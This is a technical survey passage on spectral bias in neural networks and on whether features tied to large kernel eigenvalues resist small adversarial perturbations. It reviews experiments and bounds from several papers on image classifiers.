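Basri and colleagues tested the predicted rates by training networks on one wave at a time until the error fell to 5% of its starting value. On the circle, where the theory predicts $k^2$, the number of training passes grew as $k^{1.94}$ for both a two-layer network with biases and a network with five hidden layers, and as $k^{2.11}$ for a residual network with ten. On an ordinary sphere, the exponents were 2.87 for the two-layer network and 3.13 for the residual network, against a predicted 3. With a two-class task and cross-entropy loss, the exponent on the circle was 2.34. All these networks had finite width, with only 256 units per layer in the deep ones, so the scaling holds somewhat outside the conditions of the proof.

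The name "spectral bias" comes from *On the Spectral Bias of Neural Networks* (Rahaman, Baratin and colleagues, 2018). They trained a ReLU network with six layers of 256 units to reproduce a sum of ten sine waves on the interval from 0 to 1, with frequencies 5, 10 and so on up to 50. Training ran for 80,000 steps on 200 evenly spaced points. Every 100 steps they measured how much of each wave the network's output contained, and they averaged the results over ten runs with different random phases. The network learned the low frequencies first, even when the target's amplitudes rose from 0.1 for the lowest frequency to 1 for the highest, so it was not simply fitting the largest components first. They used the Adam optimiser, so the effect isn't limited to plain gradient descent.

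Photographs and scanned digits have too many dimensions for a full frequency analysis, so Rahaman and colleagues tested indirectly whether networks learn low frequencies first on such data. They took two classes of MNIST digits and added to the target labels a wave that oscillates with the length of the input vector. Low-frequency waves hurt the network's performance on clean labels from the start of training. With high-frequency waves, performance on clean labels first improved to nearly the level it would have reached without the wave, then worsened as the network began to fit the wave. In a variant that used the eigenfunctions of a Gaussian kernel as a stand-in for frequency, the network matched the true labels at about step 200 and fitted the high-frequency noise later.

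Xu and colleagues independently observed the same order and named it the frequency principle. An early version, *Training behavior of deep neural network in frequency domain* (2018), examined MNIST and CIFAR-10 only along the direction in input space in which the pictures vary most. The 2019 paper adds a test that covers all directions. For each training picture, Xu and colleagues averaged the labels of the other pictures, giving nearby ones more weight. This average is the low-frequency part of the label, and the remainder is the high-frequency part. They split the network's output in the same way and compared each part with its target during training. The relative error fell much faster for the low-frequency part than for the high-frequency part, over a range of neighbourhood sizes. This was true of a fully connected network on MNIST, and of a small convolutional network and the much larger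 VGG16 on CIFAR-10.

Of these experiments, this one is the closest to the classifiers whose robustness is at issue, but it tests the order of fitting only at the training images. An attacker moves to points between and around those images, where a function can still change sharply even if its value at every training image agrees with the labels of neighbouring images.

Some iterative methods fit high frequencies first. Xu and colleagues solved a differential equation with a network and also with the Jacobi method, a classical method that repeatedly improves a guess. The network fitted the low frequencies first, while the Jacobi method started with the high ones.

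### Data that lie unevenly

Basri, Galun and colleagues (2020), in *Frequency Bias in Neural Networks for Input of Non-Uniform Density*, worked out what happens on the circle when some regions contain more training points than others. Let $p(\theta)$ be the density of the data, constant within each region. For the two-layer network with biases, every eigenfunction $f$ with eigenvalue $\lambda$ satisfies

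$$f''(\theta)=-\frac{p(\theta)}{\pi\lambda}\,f(\theta).$$

A wave of frequency $\kappa$ satisfies $f''=-\kappa^2f$, so within a region the eigenfunction is a wave with $\kappa=\sqrt{p/(\pi\lambda)}$. The frequency of an eigenfunction therefore varies with the density of the data, and it oscillates twice as fast where the data are four times as dense. Solving for the eigenvalue gives $\lambda=p/(\pi\kappa^2)$, so the time to fit a wave of frequency $\kappa$ in a region is proportional to $\kappa^2/p$.

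Basri and colleagues checked this with three regions whose densities were in the ratio 1:2:4, and the measured fitting speeds had median ratios of 1:1.96:3.89. When one hemisphere of an ordinary sphere was two, three or four times as dense as the other, it was fitted only 1.76, 2.45 and 2.99 times as fast. The researchers attribute the shortfall to sampling. For spheres, the rule is a conjecture. *Tuning Frequency Bias in Neural Network Training with Nonuniform Data* (2022) uses a different method to prove that the bias towards low frequencies persists when the data are unevenly distributed.

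Uneven data density weakens the link between "early" and "smooth", which matters for robustness. In one illustration in the 2020 paper, the target is a slow wave plus a fast one. The network took 40 passes through the data to fit the slow wave well where data were sparse, and by then it had already fitted most of the fast wave where data were dense. A network stopped early can therefore be smooth in one part of input space and steep in another.

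Uneven data can also give different eigenvalues to functions of the same frequency. In the four-point example, the right–left feature is $\cos\theta$ and the upper–lower feature is $\sin\theta$. Both have frequency 1, so their eigenvalues would be equal on evenly spread data. Frequency alone therefore cannot explain why training fits one early and the other late.

The shape of the data matters as well as its density. Rahaman and colleagues placed their training points along a closed curve in the plane, either a circle or a flower, and asked the network to fit waves of frequency 20 to 200 along the curve. The more petals the flower had, the weaker the bias toward low frequencies became and the faster the network learned the high ones. The flower's curve bends back and forth, so a function that varies gently across the plane can oscillate rapidly along it. High frequency in the input space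 slows learning, but a label that changes often along the data need not have a high frequency in that space.

Depth has less effect. In the 2020 paper, the eigenfunctions of a ten-layer fully connected network looked the same as those of the two-layer network, on both even and uneven data. The eigenvalues of deep networks declined more gradually at low frequencies, so the networks learned frequencies 6 to 10 almost as fast as 1 to 5. Basri and colleagues also proved that the eigenvectors of the NTK govern training in deep networks of finite width, but only if the width grows at least as the 24th power of the number of training examples.

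### When the eigenvectors are not waves

The symmetry argument covers fully connected networks, but most image classifiers are convolutional, which means they apply the same small filters at every position in the image. *On the Spectral Bias of Convolutional Neural Tangent and Gaussian Process Kernels* (Geifman, Galun and colleagues, 2022) shows that the eigenfunctions for such networks are products of spherical harmonics, one for each pixel, when each pixel's colour vector is scaled to length 1 and these vectors are uniformly distributed on the sphere. A feature then has a separate frequency at every pixel instead of one overall. The eigenvalues still decline polynomially, at a rate that depends on how the network combines pixels from layer to layer.

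Ainslie and colleagues modelled Adam as gradient descent with a rescaled kernel and found that eigenvectors can be very different from waves. They trained five models to solve a differential equation, each taking the force at every point of a grid and returning the solution at those points. In the models that did not fully learn the task, the remaining error was mostly in eigenvectors with small or zero eigenvalues, as kernel theory predicts. But only some models had eigenvectors that resembled sine waves. Each eigenvector covered one or a few frequencies in the models with layers built from sine waves, while in the fully connected models each mixed all frequencies about as evenly as a random direction would.

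The fully connected models therefore did not learn each frequency at its own rate. Beyond the lowest frequencies, their error was nearly the same size at every frequency and shrank at all of them together. But the error relative to the size of the true solution grew with frequency, because the true solution has less content at higher frequencies. Anyone who looked only at relative error would have concluded that the models learned the high frequencies last.

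This is a reason to interpret the photograph experiments carefully. Xu and colleagues measured relative error, and they report that low frequencies dominate the labels of MNIST and CIFAR-10, so part of the ordering they saw could have the same cause. The objection doesn't apply to Rahaman and colleagues' sine waves, because the target's fast waves were at least as large as the slow ones. The analogy is also loose, because frequency in the differential equation refers to variation across the grid of the output, not to how a classifier's score responds when its input changes.

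The data alone determined the order in which the linear models learned frequencies. They learned all frequencies at the same rate when the training forces contained each one equally, but learned the low frequencies first when the forces were smooth, with variance falling as $k^{-4}$. Training follows the eigenvectors of the kernel on the training data, so "low frequency first" describes the order well only when those eigenvectors are waves.

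### Low-frequency functions and simple functions

Spectral bias is one version of simplicity bias, the tendency of training to find simple functions before, or instead of, complex ones. "Simple" can be defined in different ways, and in spectral bias it means low-frequency.

Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues (2019), in *SGD on Neural Networks Learns Functions of Increasing Complexity*, started from a different standard and took linear classifiers as the simplest. They trained convolutional networks on two-class tasks, such as telling the first five CIFAR-10 classes from the last five. Then they asked how much of the network's success a linear classifier could account for. Their measure is

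$$\mu_Y(F;L)=I(F;Y)-I(F;Y\,|\,L),$$

where $F$ is the network's guess, $L$ the linear classifier's guess and $Y$ the label. The first term is the information that the network's guess carries about the label. The second is the information it still adds for someone who already knows the linear guess.

When the network first performed as well as the linear classifier on the CIFAR-10 task, the linear classifier accounted for 80% of the network's information about the label. An equally accurate classifier that made its errors at random would have accounted for 31%, so the early network resembled a linear classifier in more than its accuracy. The amount that the linear classifier explained then stayed level until the end of training, so the network kept what it had learned early, as the kernel formula also implies.

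Nakkiran and colleagues extended the test to more complex stages by comparing an 18-layer network with simpler convolutional networks of two, four and six layers. Each simpler network accounted for the large network's performance up to some point and then levelled off, with the shallower ones levelling off earlier. At its matching point, the six-layer model accounted for 72% of the large network's performance, compared with 40% for a random classifier of the same accuracy. The stages were less distinct for four and six layers than for two. They suggest that the number of layers may be an imperfect measure of complexity, but leave open what the right measure is.

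They also warn that a network can agree with a linear classifier on nearly all photographs and still have an intricate, nonlinear decision boundary between them. Their experiment therefore supports a claim about the order in which networks learn predictive information, but gives no direct evidence that an early network is smooth in the region around a photograph that an attacker searches.

When the data are spread evenly over a sphere, the linear functions are exactly the harmonics of degree 1, so "linear first" and "low frequency first" are the same prediction, apart from the constant function.

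A function can have a short description and still have high frequency. One example is parity, the rule for whether a string of bits contains an even or an odd number of ones. A person can state it in a sentence, and a short program can compute it. But flipping any one bit changes the answer, which makes parity the highest-frequency function on bit strings, as Belis, Bowles and colleagues (2026) explain in *Spectral methods*. Networks have difficulty with parity, and Xu and colleagues attribute their poor performance on new examples to its high frequency. Frequency, not description length, therefore matches what networks do in this case.

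Outside the kernel regime, frequency can also fail to predict how quickly a component is learned. *SGD learning on neural networks* (2023) studies targets that depend on only a few of the inputs, and finds that training learns their parts in sequence. The training time depends on the target's "leap", roughly the largest number of new inputs that the network must discover at once. When the inputs are $+1$ or $-1$, the product $x_1x_2x_3$ on its own is a parity of three bits and has a leap of 3. The network learns the same product much faster in the target $x_1+x_1x_2+x_1x_2x_3$, because each term introduces only one new input and the earlier terms lead the network to the later ones. A fixed kernel cannot produce this effect, because it fits each component at a rate that does not depend on the others.

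## Why a feature with a large eigenvalue should resist small perturbations

The third claim is that features from the top eigenvectors survive small attacks. This needs its own argument, because it does not follow from those features being fitted early or varying slowly. The argument is short and exact for linear features under an ℓ2 attack. For the features of a network's kernel, it guarantees robustness near the top of the spectrum but proves nothing about features near the bottom.

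### The rule for linear features

Suppose the pictures average to zero and a feature is $u\cdot x$, where $x$ is a picture and $u$ is a list of pixel weights with length 1. If $u$ is a principal component, meaning an eigenvector of the pictures' covariance matrix, with eigenvalue $\lambda$, then the average of $(u\cdot x)^2$ over the pictures is $\lambda$, so the feature's typical size is $\sqrt\lambda$. An attacker with an ℓ2 budget of $\varepsilon$ can shift the feature by at most $\varepsilon$, by moving the picture straight along $u$. On a typical picture, the feature therefore keeps its sign if $\sqrt\lambda>\varepsilon$. This is why a budget of 0.3 flipped the sign of only the smaller feature in the four-point example.

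For the linear kernel $x\cdot x'$, the matching eigenvalue of the Gram matrix is $n\lambda$, where $n$ is the number of training images. Both eigenvalues therefore rank the features in the same order, and gradient descent on a linear classifier fits the features with the largest eigenvalues first.

Under ℓ∞, the argument of Goodfellow and colleagues about weighted sums applies, and the attacker can shift the feature by $\varepsilon\sum_i|u_i|$. For a pattern of length 1 over $d$ pixel values, the sum lies between 1 and $\sqrt d$, depending on how widely the pattern spreads over the picture. For CIFAR-10, with $d=3{,}072$, the usual budgets give:

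| Pattern of length 1 | Sum of absolute weights | Shift at ℓ2 budget 0.5 | Shift at ℓ∞ budget 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A single pixel value | 1 | 0.5 | 0.03 |
| A wave across the whole picture | 50 | 0.5 | 1.57 |
| The same weight on every value | 55 | 0.5 | 1.74 |

Goh (2019), in *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features*, put size and predictive value into one formula. Divide the feature by $\sqrt\lambda$ so that it has variance 1, call the result $f$, and measure its usefulness by its correlation with the label. Under attack the correlation becomes

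$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\inf_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} y f(x+\delta)\Big]=\mathbb{E}[y f(x)]-\varepsilon\,\frac{\|u\|_*}{\sqrt\lambda}.$$

The dual norm $\|u\|_*$ is the most that an attack of size 1 can change $u\cdot x$, so it is 1 under ℓ2 and $\sum_i|u_i|$ under ℓ∞. Ranking equally predictive features by eigenvalue therefore gives the same order as ranking them by robustness under ℓ2. Under ℓ∞, the robustness ranking depends on $\sqrt\lambda/\sum_i|u_i|$, so it can differ from the eigenvalue ranking.

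How much it differs depends on the shapes of the patterns. Waves of different wavelengths have nearly the same sum, so the two orders almost agree among patterns that cover the whole picture. The order can reverse only if a low-eigenvalue pattern is concentrated on a few pixels, and data can be constructed in which this happens. Experiments with sparse principal components, which put their weight on few pixels, show that the sum matters in practice. In *Sparse Representations Improve Adversarial Robustness of Neural Network Classifiers* (2025), classifiers built on sparse components stayed accurate at ℓ∞ budgets where those built on ordinary components collapsed. Under ℓ2 attacks, both kinds declined more gradually.

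### When features are not equally predictive

The condition that features be equally predictive rarely holds. Goh plotted the principal components for telling trucks from frogs in CIFAR-10, and the less robust ones were also less useful. No single component was both useful and non-robust.

Weak features can combine into a useful but fragile one. Suppose 100 uncorrelated features each have size 0.1 and a correlation of 0.05 with the label. Their sum, with the right signs and rescaled to variance 1, has a correlation of $0.05\times\sqrt{100}=0.5$. The penalty for an ℓ2 attack is still $\varepsilon/0.1$, the same as for a single feature, so an attack with a budget of 0.1 lowers the correlation from 0.5 to −0.5. Features with small eigenvalues can therefore supply much of a classifier's accuracy and most of its fragility, even if each looks useless by itself.

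Goh also constructed a useful, non-robust feature by mixing a robust, useful feature with a fragile, useless one. The mixture counts as non-robust under Ilyas and colleagues' definition, although its predictive part is robust. They conceded this, but replied that such mixtures can't explain their relabelling experiment with fixed targets, in which the robust part pointed to the wrong class.

Experiments on CIFAR-10 support the idea that low-variance directions carry a fragile signal. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) reports that a standard network reached about 39% test accuracy from the lowest-variance end of the spectrum, compared with 10% for guessing. The signal there was too small to use for robust classification. Another experiment in the paper removed components 17–512 from the images. Standard training on what remained reached 86% test accuracy, while robust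 training reached only 35% robust accuracy.

The first 16 components hold about 72% of the variance, so their eigenvalues are on average about 490 times those of the rest, and their typical sizes about 22 times. That factor of 22 is a wide gap under ℓ2, but it is smaller than the factor of 55 by which the ℓ∞ shift can vary.

Attacks on trained networks follow the order only loosely. *On margin-based generalization prediction in deep neural networks* (2024) finds that the top principal components contribute very little to adversarial perturbations, as the rule predicts. But individual components in the middle of the spectrum contribute more than those at the bottom. A linear model may explain this. A least-squares classifier gives a component with eigenvalue $\lambda$ and label correlation $\rho$ a weight of $\rho/\sqrt\lambda$, and an ℓ2 attacker changes the image along each component in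 proportion to its weight. A middle component can therefore have a larger weight than a bottom one if it predicts the label much better. A small perturbation can overturn a bottom component, but this has little effect on the classifier's output if the component's weight is small.

*A High Dimensional Statistical Model for Adversarial Training* (2024) scores each principal component by its contribution to the margin minus a term for the budget, a measure much like Goh's. It separates robust components from non-robust ones with a cut-off set by hand, at a different value for each data set.

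The robustness of a whole linear classifier, too, depends on the attack. *Bridging the Gap Between Adversarial Robustness and Optimization Bias* (Faghri, Gowal and colleagues, 2021) considers training sets that a linear classifier can label without error. Among the classifiers that label every picture correctly with an output of at least 1 in size, the most robust is the one whose weights have the smallest norm, using the dual of the norm that measures the attack. The optimiser determines which classifier training finds. Under an exponential loss and with suitably small steps, gradient descent converges to the direction most robust to ℓ2 attacks. Coordinate descent, which changes only one weight at a time, converges to the direction most robust to ℓ∞ attacks.

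Here, gradient descent ends at the most ℓ2-robust of the classifiers that label every training picture correctly. Robustness can still fall late in training, as the fourth claim says, because a classifier stopped earlier may mislabel a few hard pictures but keep its decision boundary farther from the others. The result also concerns only the training pictures.

### The kernel version

The features $f^{(i)}$ of a neural network's kernel are generally not linear in the pixels, but they are linear in other coordinates. Any kernel can be written as an inner product $\Theta(x,x')=\Phi(x)\cdot\Phi(x')$, where the feature map $\Phi$ turns an input into a longer, possibly infinite, list of numbers. For the NTK these numbers are the gradients of the output with respect to the weights. A function in the kernel's function space has the form $f(x)=w\cdot\Phi(x)$, and its norm $\|f\|$ is the length of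 the shortest such $w$. It follows that

$$|f(x+\delta)-f(x)|\le\|f\|\,\|\Phi(x+\delta)-\Phi(x)\| .$$

A function of the form $\Theta(x,X)a$ has squared norm $a^\top\Theta a$. For $f^{(i)}$ the coefficients are $a=\lambda_i^{-1}v_i\,v_i^\top Y$, so

$$\|f^{(i)}\|^2=\frac{(v_i^\top Y)^2}{\lambda_i}.$$

A small eigenvalue therefore means a large norm, which allows the feature to be steep.

Whether an attack changes the sign also depends on the feature's size. On the training picture $x_j$, the feature equals the $j$-th entry of $v_i$ times $v_i^\top Y$. Since $v_i$ has length 1 and $n$ entries, a typical entry is about $1/\sqrt n$. Suppose that $\Phi$ is $L$-Lipschitz, meaning that it never moves two inputs apart by more than $L$ times their distance. Then an ℓ2 change of length $\|\delta\|$ shifts the feature by at most $L\|\delta\|\,|v_i^\top Y|/\sqrt{\lambda_i}$, and the sign at a typical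 training picture is safe as long as

$$\|\delta\|<\frac1L\sqrt{\frac{\lambda_i}{n}} .$$

The label term cancels because it scales the feature and its steepness equally. For the linear kernel, $L=1$ and $\lambda_i=n\lambda$, so the radius is again $\sqrt\lambda$.

The radius was exact for linear features, but here it only guarantees that no attack inside it can change the sign. An attack outside it may or may not succeed, because the bound allows for the steepest function with the given norm, and $f^{(i)}$ may be much less steep. The argument therefore proves that features with large eigenvalues are robust, but not that features with small eigenvalues are fragile.

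The four-point example shows how loose the guarantee can be. For its kernel, two inputs of length 1 at an angle of $\theta$ radians satisfy

$$\|\Phi(x)-\Phi(x')\|^2=1-\cos\theta+\frac{\theta}{\pi}\cos\theta .$$

If the attacker can move the points only around the circle, the inequality guarantees that the right–left feature keeps its sign under rotations of up to 26° and the upper–lower feature under rotations of up to 2.8°. The signs change at 75° and 15°, respectively. The inequality gives the right order of robustness, but the upper–lower feature withstands rotations more than five times as large as the guaranteed 2.8°.

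### ReLU networks weaken the guarantee

At small angles the squared distance above is about $\theta/\pi$, so the distance grows as $\sqrt\theta$. The slope of a square root is infinite at zero, so the feature map is not Lipschitz for any constant $L$. Bietti and Mairal prove this for the NTK of a two-layer ReLU network with both layers trained, even when all inputs have length 1. Functions of norm 1 in the NTK's function space can therefore be arbitrarily steep. The gradients with respect to the first-layer weights cause this steepness. If only the output layer is trained, the feature map is Lipschitz with $L=1$.

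The full map still satisfies a weaker condition similar to Hölder continuity, in which the distance between outputs grows at most like a power of the distance between inputs. If the original picture has length 1 and the attacker moves it by $r$, its features move by at most $\sqrt r+2r$. For small eigenvalues, the guaranteed radius is then about $\lambda_i/n$ instead of $\sqrt{\lambda_i/n}$.

| $\lambda_i/n$ | Guaranteed radius, Lipschitz map with L = 1 | Guaranteed radius, two-layer ReLU NTK |
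|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.25 |
| 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.0073 |
| 0.0001 | 0.01 | 0.0001 |

These radii are small compared with the usual budgets. A CIFAR-10 image whose pixel values have a root-mean-square of 0.5 has length 28, so an ℓ2 budget of 0.5 is 1.8% of its length. After the images are rescaled to length 1, the bound protects a feature against this budget only if $\lambda_i/n$ is at least 0.029. For this kernel the values of $\lambda_i/n$ add up to 2, so at most 68 of up to 50,000 features can meet that threshold. An ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 allows a total change of length 1.74, against which the bound can protect at most 14 features. The actual counts should be lower because the first eigenvalue usually takes a large share of the total. In the MNIST example of Jacot and colleagues, it was 42 times the second.

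Smooth alternatives to the ReLU restore the Lipschitz property. For softplus, a rounded version of the ReLU, Bietti and Mairal compute $L\approx1.75$ on inputs of length 1. Their bound for deep convolutional ReLU networks loosens as layers are added. They also point out that a finite-width network does not belong to the function space of the limiting kernel. It may therefore be less stable than these bounds suggest, which they name as a possible source of adversarial examples.

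### Bringing in the labels

Tsilivis and Kempe observed that robust features lie at the top of the spectrum but did not prove it. Singh, Sabanayagam and colleagues set out to prove this in *Robust Feature Inference* (2023). They study models of the form $h(x)=\beta\cdot\phi(x)$, where $\phi$ can be a kernel's feature map or the last hidden layer of a trained network. They assume that $\phi$ is $L$-Lipschitz and that the labels equal $h(x)$ plus noise of variance at most $\sigma^2$. They measure a feature's robustness by the average of the label times the feature's output after the worst ℓ2 change of length $\Delta$ to the input.

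Let $u$ be an eigenvector of $\Sigma=\mathbb{E}[\phi(x)\phi(x)^\top]$ with eigenvalue $\lambda$. For the part of the model that lies along $u$, their Theorem 3.2 gives

$$\text{robustness}\ \ge\ \lambda(\beta\cdot u)^2-L\Delta\,\|\beta\|\sqrt{\sigma^2+\beta^\top\Sigma\beta}.$$

The subtracted term is the same for every eigenvector, so Singh and colleagues rank eigenvectors by the score $\lambda(\beta\cdot u)^2$. They use this score to prune the last layer of trained networks, which modestly improves robust accuracy.

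Singh and colleagues prove that the score $\lambda(\beta\cdot u)^2$ also equals the feature's usefulness without an attack, and they present it as good news that the most robust features are the most informative. But this weakens the score as support for the third claim, because a score that equals usefulness cannot identify features that are both useful and fragile, and Tsilivis and Kempe's explanation depends on such features.

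The problem comes from the subtracted term, which contains the length of the whole vector $\beta$, whereas an attack on the part along $u$ can exploit only $|\beta\cdot u|$. In an appendix, Singh and colleagues calculate the loss exactly for linear features with normally distributed inputs and noise. Along $u$ it comes to $\Delta\,|\beta\cdot u|\sqrt{2/\pi}\sqrt{\sigma^2+\beta^\top\Sigma\beta}$. Two directions without noise, attacked at $\Delta=0.2$, show the difference this makes:

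| | Large direction | Small direction |
|---|---|---|
| Eigenvalue $\lambda$ | 1 | 0.01 |
| Weight $\beta\cdot u$ | 0.3 | 4 |
| Score $\lambda(\beta\cdot u)^2$ | 0.09 | 0.16 |
| Exact robustness | 0.07 | −0.16 |

The score ranks the direction with the smaller eigenvalue higher, even though the attack is twice the feature's typical size in that direction and flips the feature's sign. Ranking by eigenvalue alone gives the right order here.

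In other cases the eigenvalue alone is a misleading guide to robustness. Proposition 5.1 states that gradient descent first learns the directions with large eigenvalues, and that these are "robust only if they align with the original signal direction". The proof of this order repeats the kernel-regime calculation. The alignment condition follows, without a separate derivation, from the score, which is zero when $\beta\cdot u=0$, however large the eigenvalue.

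Singh and colleagues also argue that stopping training early would have the same effect as their pruning, because gradient descent learns the high-scoring directions first. Their formula supports this only when the higher-scoring directions also have larger eigenvalues. In the table above, gradient descent learns the lower-scoring direction about a hundred times faster.

The alignment condition matters because a large eigenvalue means only that a feature varies a lot across the pictures. A small attack may be unable to change a feature unrelated to the label, but such a feature does not help a classifier. In *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026), the features with the largest eigenvalues responded to a patch added to MNIST digits and, in another data set, to the background of the picture. A patch can predict the label and withstand a small attack, but a classifier that relies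 on it will fail on pictures where the patch no longer matches the class. The paper also shows that, for clustered data, the features separating the clusters have small eigenvalues when the cluster centres are close together. The third claim therefore holds only if the differences between classes are among the large variations in the pictures.

If the kernel's gradient with respect to the input is Lipschitz, Proposition 5.2 bounds the change in an NTK feature $f^{(i)}$ under an attack of fixed size by a constant times $1/\lambda_i$. This doesn't prove that the robust NTK features are those with the largest eigenvalues, although Singh and colleagues describe it as a proof. The bound is an upper limit, so it doesn't show that features with small eigenvalues change much. It also doesn't compare the change with the feature's size, and an attack can flip the feature's sign only if the change is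 larger than that size.

The kernel-norm argument gives a better rate, $1/\sqrt{\lambda_i}$, and does compare the two. The assumption of a Lipschitz gradient also fails for ReLU networks, because their kernel has a kink at each training image, which is where an attack on that image starts.

Singh and colleagues checked the proposition on a linear network with 100 inputs and 1,000 normally distributed training points. Features with large eigenvalues changed less under attack. For a linear kernel, this must happen when the label alignments are similar, because the change is exactly proportional to $|v_i^\top Y|/\sqrt{\lambda_i}$. The experiment therefore illustrates the rule for linear features but does not test it for a nonlinear kernel.

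### Robust features from the geometry of the data

Neither the kernel-norm bound nor these propositions show that a feature must be fragile, but an earlier result comes closer to showing this. In *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features*, Garg, Sharan and colleagues (2018) asked which functions of a data set can be robust at all, without considering networks or labels. They required only that a function's values vary across the data, which excludes constant functions.

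Garg and colleagues join two points by an edge if they lie within a distance $T$ of each other. For values $v_1,\dots,v_n$ on the points, the graph's Laplacian matrix measures the disagreement between neighbours, $\sum(v_i-v_j)^2$ over all edges. The eigenvector with the smallest eigenvalue is constant. The next one has the least disagreement among all patterns with mean zero and length 1, and they use it as their feature. In the four-point example with $T=1.2$, the edges join A to B and C to D, and the feature is the right–left pattern. If an attacker moves every point by up to 0.3, the edges stay the same, so the feature does too.

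Small Laplacian eigenvalues correspond to large kernel eigenvalues. The Laplacian is $D-A$, where $A$ records the edges and $D$ the number of edges at each point. If every point has the same number of edges, $D-A$ and $A$ have the same eigenvectors, and those with the smallest eigenvalues for $D-A$ have the largest for $A$, which acts as a Gram matrix. Garg and colleagues also tried a version with an edge between every pair of pictures, weighted by a Gaussian function of their distance, which makes $A$ an ordinary kernel matrix except on its diagonal. This version did better on MNIST than the fixed-threshold version, though they tested both only with attacks designed for a different model.

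Their first theorem limits how much the feature can change when an attacker moves every point by up to $\varepsilon$:

$$2\sqrt2\,\sqrt{\frac{\lambda_2^+-\lambda_2^-}{\lambda_3^--\lambda_2^-}} .$$

Here $\lambda_2$ and $\lambda_3$ are the second and third smallest eigenvalues, and the signs mark graphs with thresholds $T+2\varepsilon$ and $T-2\varepsilon$. The feature is stable if the attack can barely change $\lambda_2$ and a clear gap separates $\lambda_2$ from $\lambda_3$. When the gap is small, the attack can rotate the two eigenvectors into each other. Another theorem covers the leading $k$ eigenvectors as a group, up to a linear transformation, and requires only a gap between the last of their eigenvalues and the next one.

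Their Theorem 4 is the partial converse. If some function that varies across the data is robust to changes of size $\varepsilon$, then the graph feature with threshold $2\varepsilon/3$ is robust to changes of size $\varepsilon/6$, with a loss that depends on the graph. So if the graph feature is fragile enough, no function that varies across the data is robust. The theorem concerns the best feature a data set allows, so it doesn't prove that features further down the spectrum are fragile. It also requires data points to have neighbours within a distance comparable to $\varepsilon$, which for most real data would take an extremely large training set. Garg and colleagues regard the theorem as mainly of theoretical interest.

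They did find some connection. For each of the 45 pairs of MNIST digits, they calculated a bound of this kind and adversarially trained a small network to tell the two digits apart. After they removed one outlier, the bound had a correlation of 0.52 with the network's error under an ℓ2 attack of size 1.

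## How robust the features of network kernels are when measured

The theory supports only half of the third claim. It guarantees some robustness for features with large eigenvalues but doesn't show that features with smaller eigenvalues are fragile. Tsilivis and Kempe tested both halves by attacking the features of several kernels one at a time.

### The experiment

Tsilivis and Kempe used the exact kernels of seven infinitely wide networks: fully connected networks of five depths and convolutional networks of two. The tasks were recognising the ten MNIST digits and telling CIFAR-10 cars from airplanes. The published results for each task come from 10,000 pictures. The car–airplane kernels used 5,000 of each class. For MNIST, the main text gives 50,000 training pictures, but the supplement, which contains all the MNIST feature plots, gives 10,000.

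A Gram matrix of that size has 10,000 eigenvectors, and each yields a feature $f^{(i)}$. Tsilivis and Kempe plotted the first 100. They measured each feature's accuracy on held-out images, then attacked every image with FGSM, aimed at that feature alone, and measured the accuracy again. The attacks had an ℓ∞ limit of 0.3 for MNIST and 8/255 for CIFAR-10.

The MNIST scores are very low because each feature can predict only two of the ten digits, so its accuracy cannot go much above 20%, compared with 10% for guessing. Each feature equals $v_i^\top Y$ multiplied by a number, $s_i(x)$, that depends on the picture. With two classes, $v_i^\top Y$ is a single number, and only its sign affects the feature's prediction. With ten digits, it is a list of ten numbers, one for each digit. The feature predicts the digit with the largest number when $s_i(x)$ is positive and the digit with the smallest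 when it is negative.

On cars and airplanes, the best features reached roughly 80% accuracy without an attack, and the most robust reached roughly 60% under attack. Some of the 100 features scored below 50% even without an attack. The training labels determine the sign of $v_i^\top Y$, and that sign may be wrong for new pictures if the feature has little connection to the label.

For both tasks and all the kernels, features from the top eigenvectors tended to be robust. Many of the others were useful but had close to zero accuracy under attack. All 100 features come from the top 1% of the spectrum, so the change from mostly robust to mostly fragile happens within that 1%.

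The order is not strict. Tsilivis and Kempe write in their introduction that robust features "overwhelmingly" belong to the top of the spectrum, but in their results section they claim only a tendency. They also show useful, non-robust features from both earlier and later in the spectrum. They give no correlation between eigenvalue and robustness, so readers can judge the strength of the tendency only from the plots.

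### What the features look like

Tsilivis and Kempe pictured each feature by computing its gradient with respect to the pixels of a photograph, which shows whether to raise or lower each pixel to increase the feature's output. They compared the top five features of all seven kernels on one photograph of a car. The features looked similar across kernels, and some were easy to interpret. The fourth seemed to represent the picture's dominant colour, and the fifth seemed to respond to horizontal edges. The useful, non-robust features looked like random noise.

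The agreement among the five fully connected kernels is unsurprising because each kernel depends only on the lengths of two pictures and the angle between them. The convolutional kernels also use pixel positions, so their agreement with the others is better evidence that the top features come from the data and not from the architecture.

A feature based on overall colour should be hard to attack. Changing every pixel value by 8/255 shifts a picture's average colour by at most 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1, and photographs differ in average colour by much more than that. By the rule for linear features, an attack of the same size can shift a noise-like pattern by a similar amount, but such a pattern is typically much weaker in a photograph, so the shift can easily change the sign of the feature.

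A feature can be robust in this sense without describing the object. Airplanes often appear against a blue sky, so colour could help a classifier identify them without it responding to the airplane itself. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* reports similar behaviour in other data, using Tsilivis and Kempe's definition of a feature and their method of visualising it. When the task was to classify whether a person's hair was blonde, the features with the largest eigenvalues responded mainly to the edges of the face or to the background. The paper also reports that shortcut attributes predicted the label less well than the attributes the classifier should have used, but matched the top eigenfunctions more closely.

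Kernel eigenvectors also correspond to recognisable features outside image classification. *Feature Identification via the Empirical NTK* (Lin, 2025) used the kernel formed from a trained network's gradients. For small networks trained on modular addition, which wraps around like the hours on a clock, the top eigenvectors matched the wave-like features that these networks are known to use. For Gemma-3-270M, a small language model, they matched grammatical features, such as parts of speech, better than the principal components of the model's internal activations did. The paper studies what the features represent, not whether they are robust to attack, so it does not replicate Tsilivis and Kempe's robustness measurements.

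### How much the measurements establish

Tsilivis and Kempe's criterion for a robust feature is weak, so very different features can meet it. If a feature has clean accuracy $\rho$ and an attack can flip a share $q$ of its correct predictions, its robust accuracy is $\rho(1-q)$. The following features are hypothetical, for a task with two equally common classes.

| Feature | Clean accuracy | Correct answers overturned | Robust accuracy |
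|---|---|---|---|
| Hard to change, unrelated to the label | 50% | 0% | 50% |
| Hard to change, predictive | 80% | 25% | 60% |
| Predictive, partly fragile | 70% | 60% | 28% |
| Predictive, fragile | 70% | 100% | 0% |

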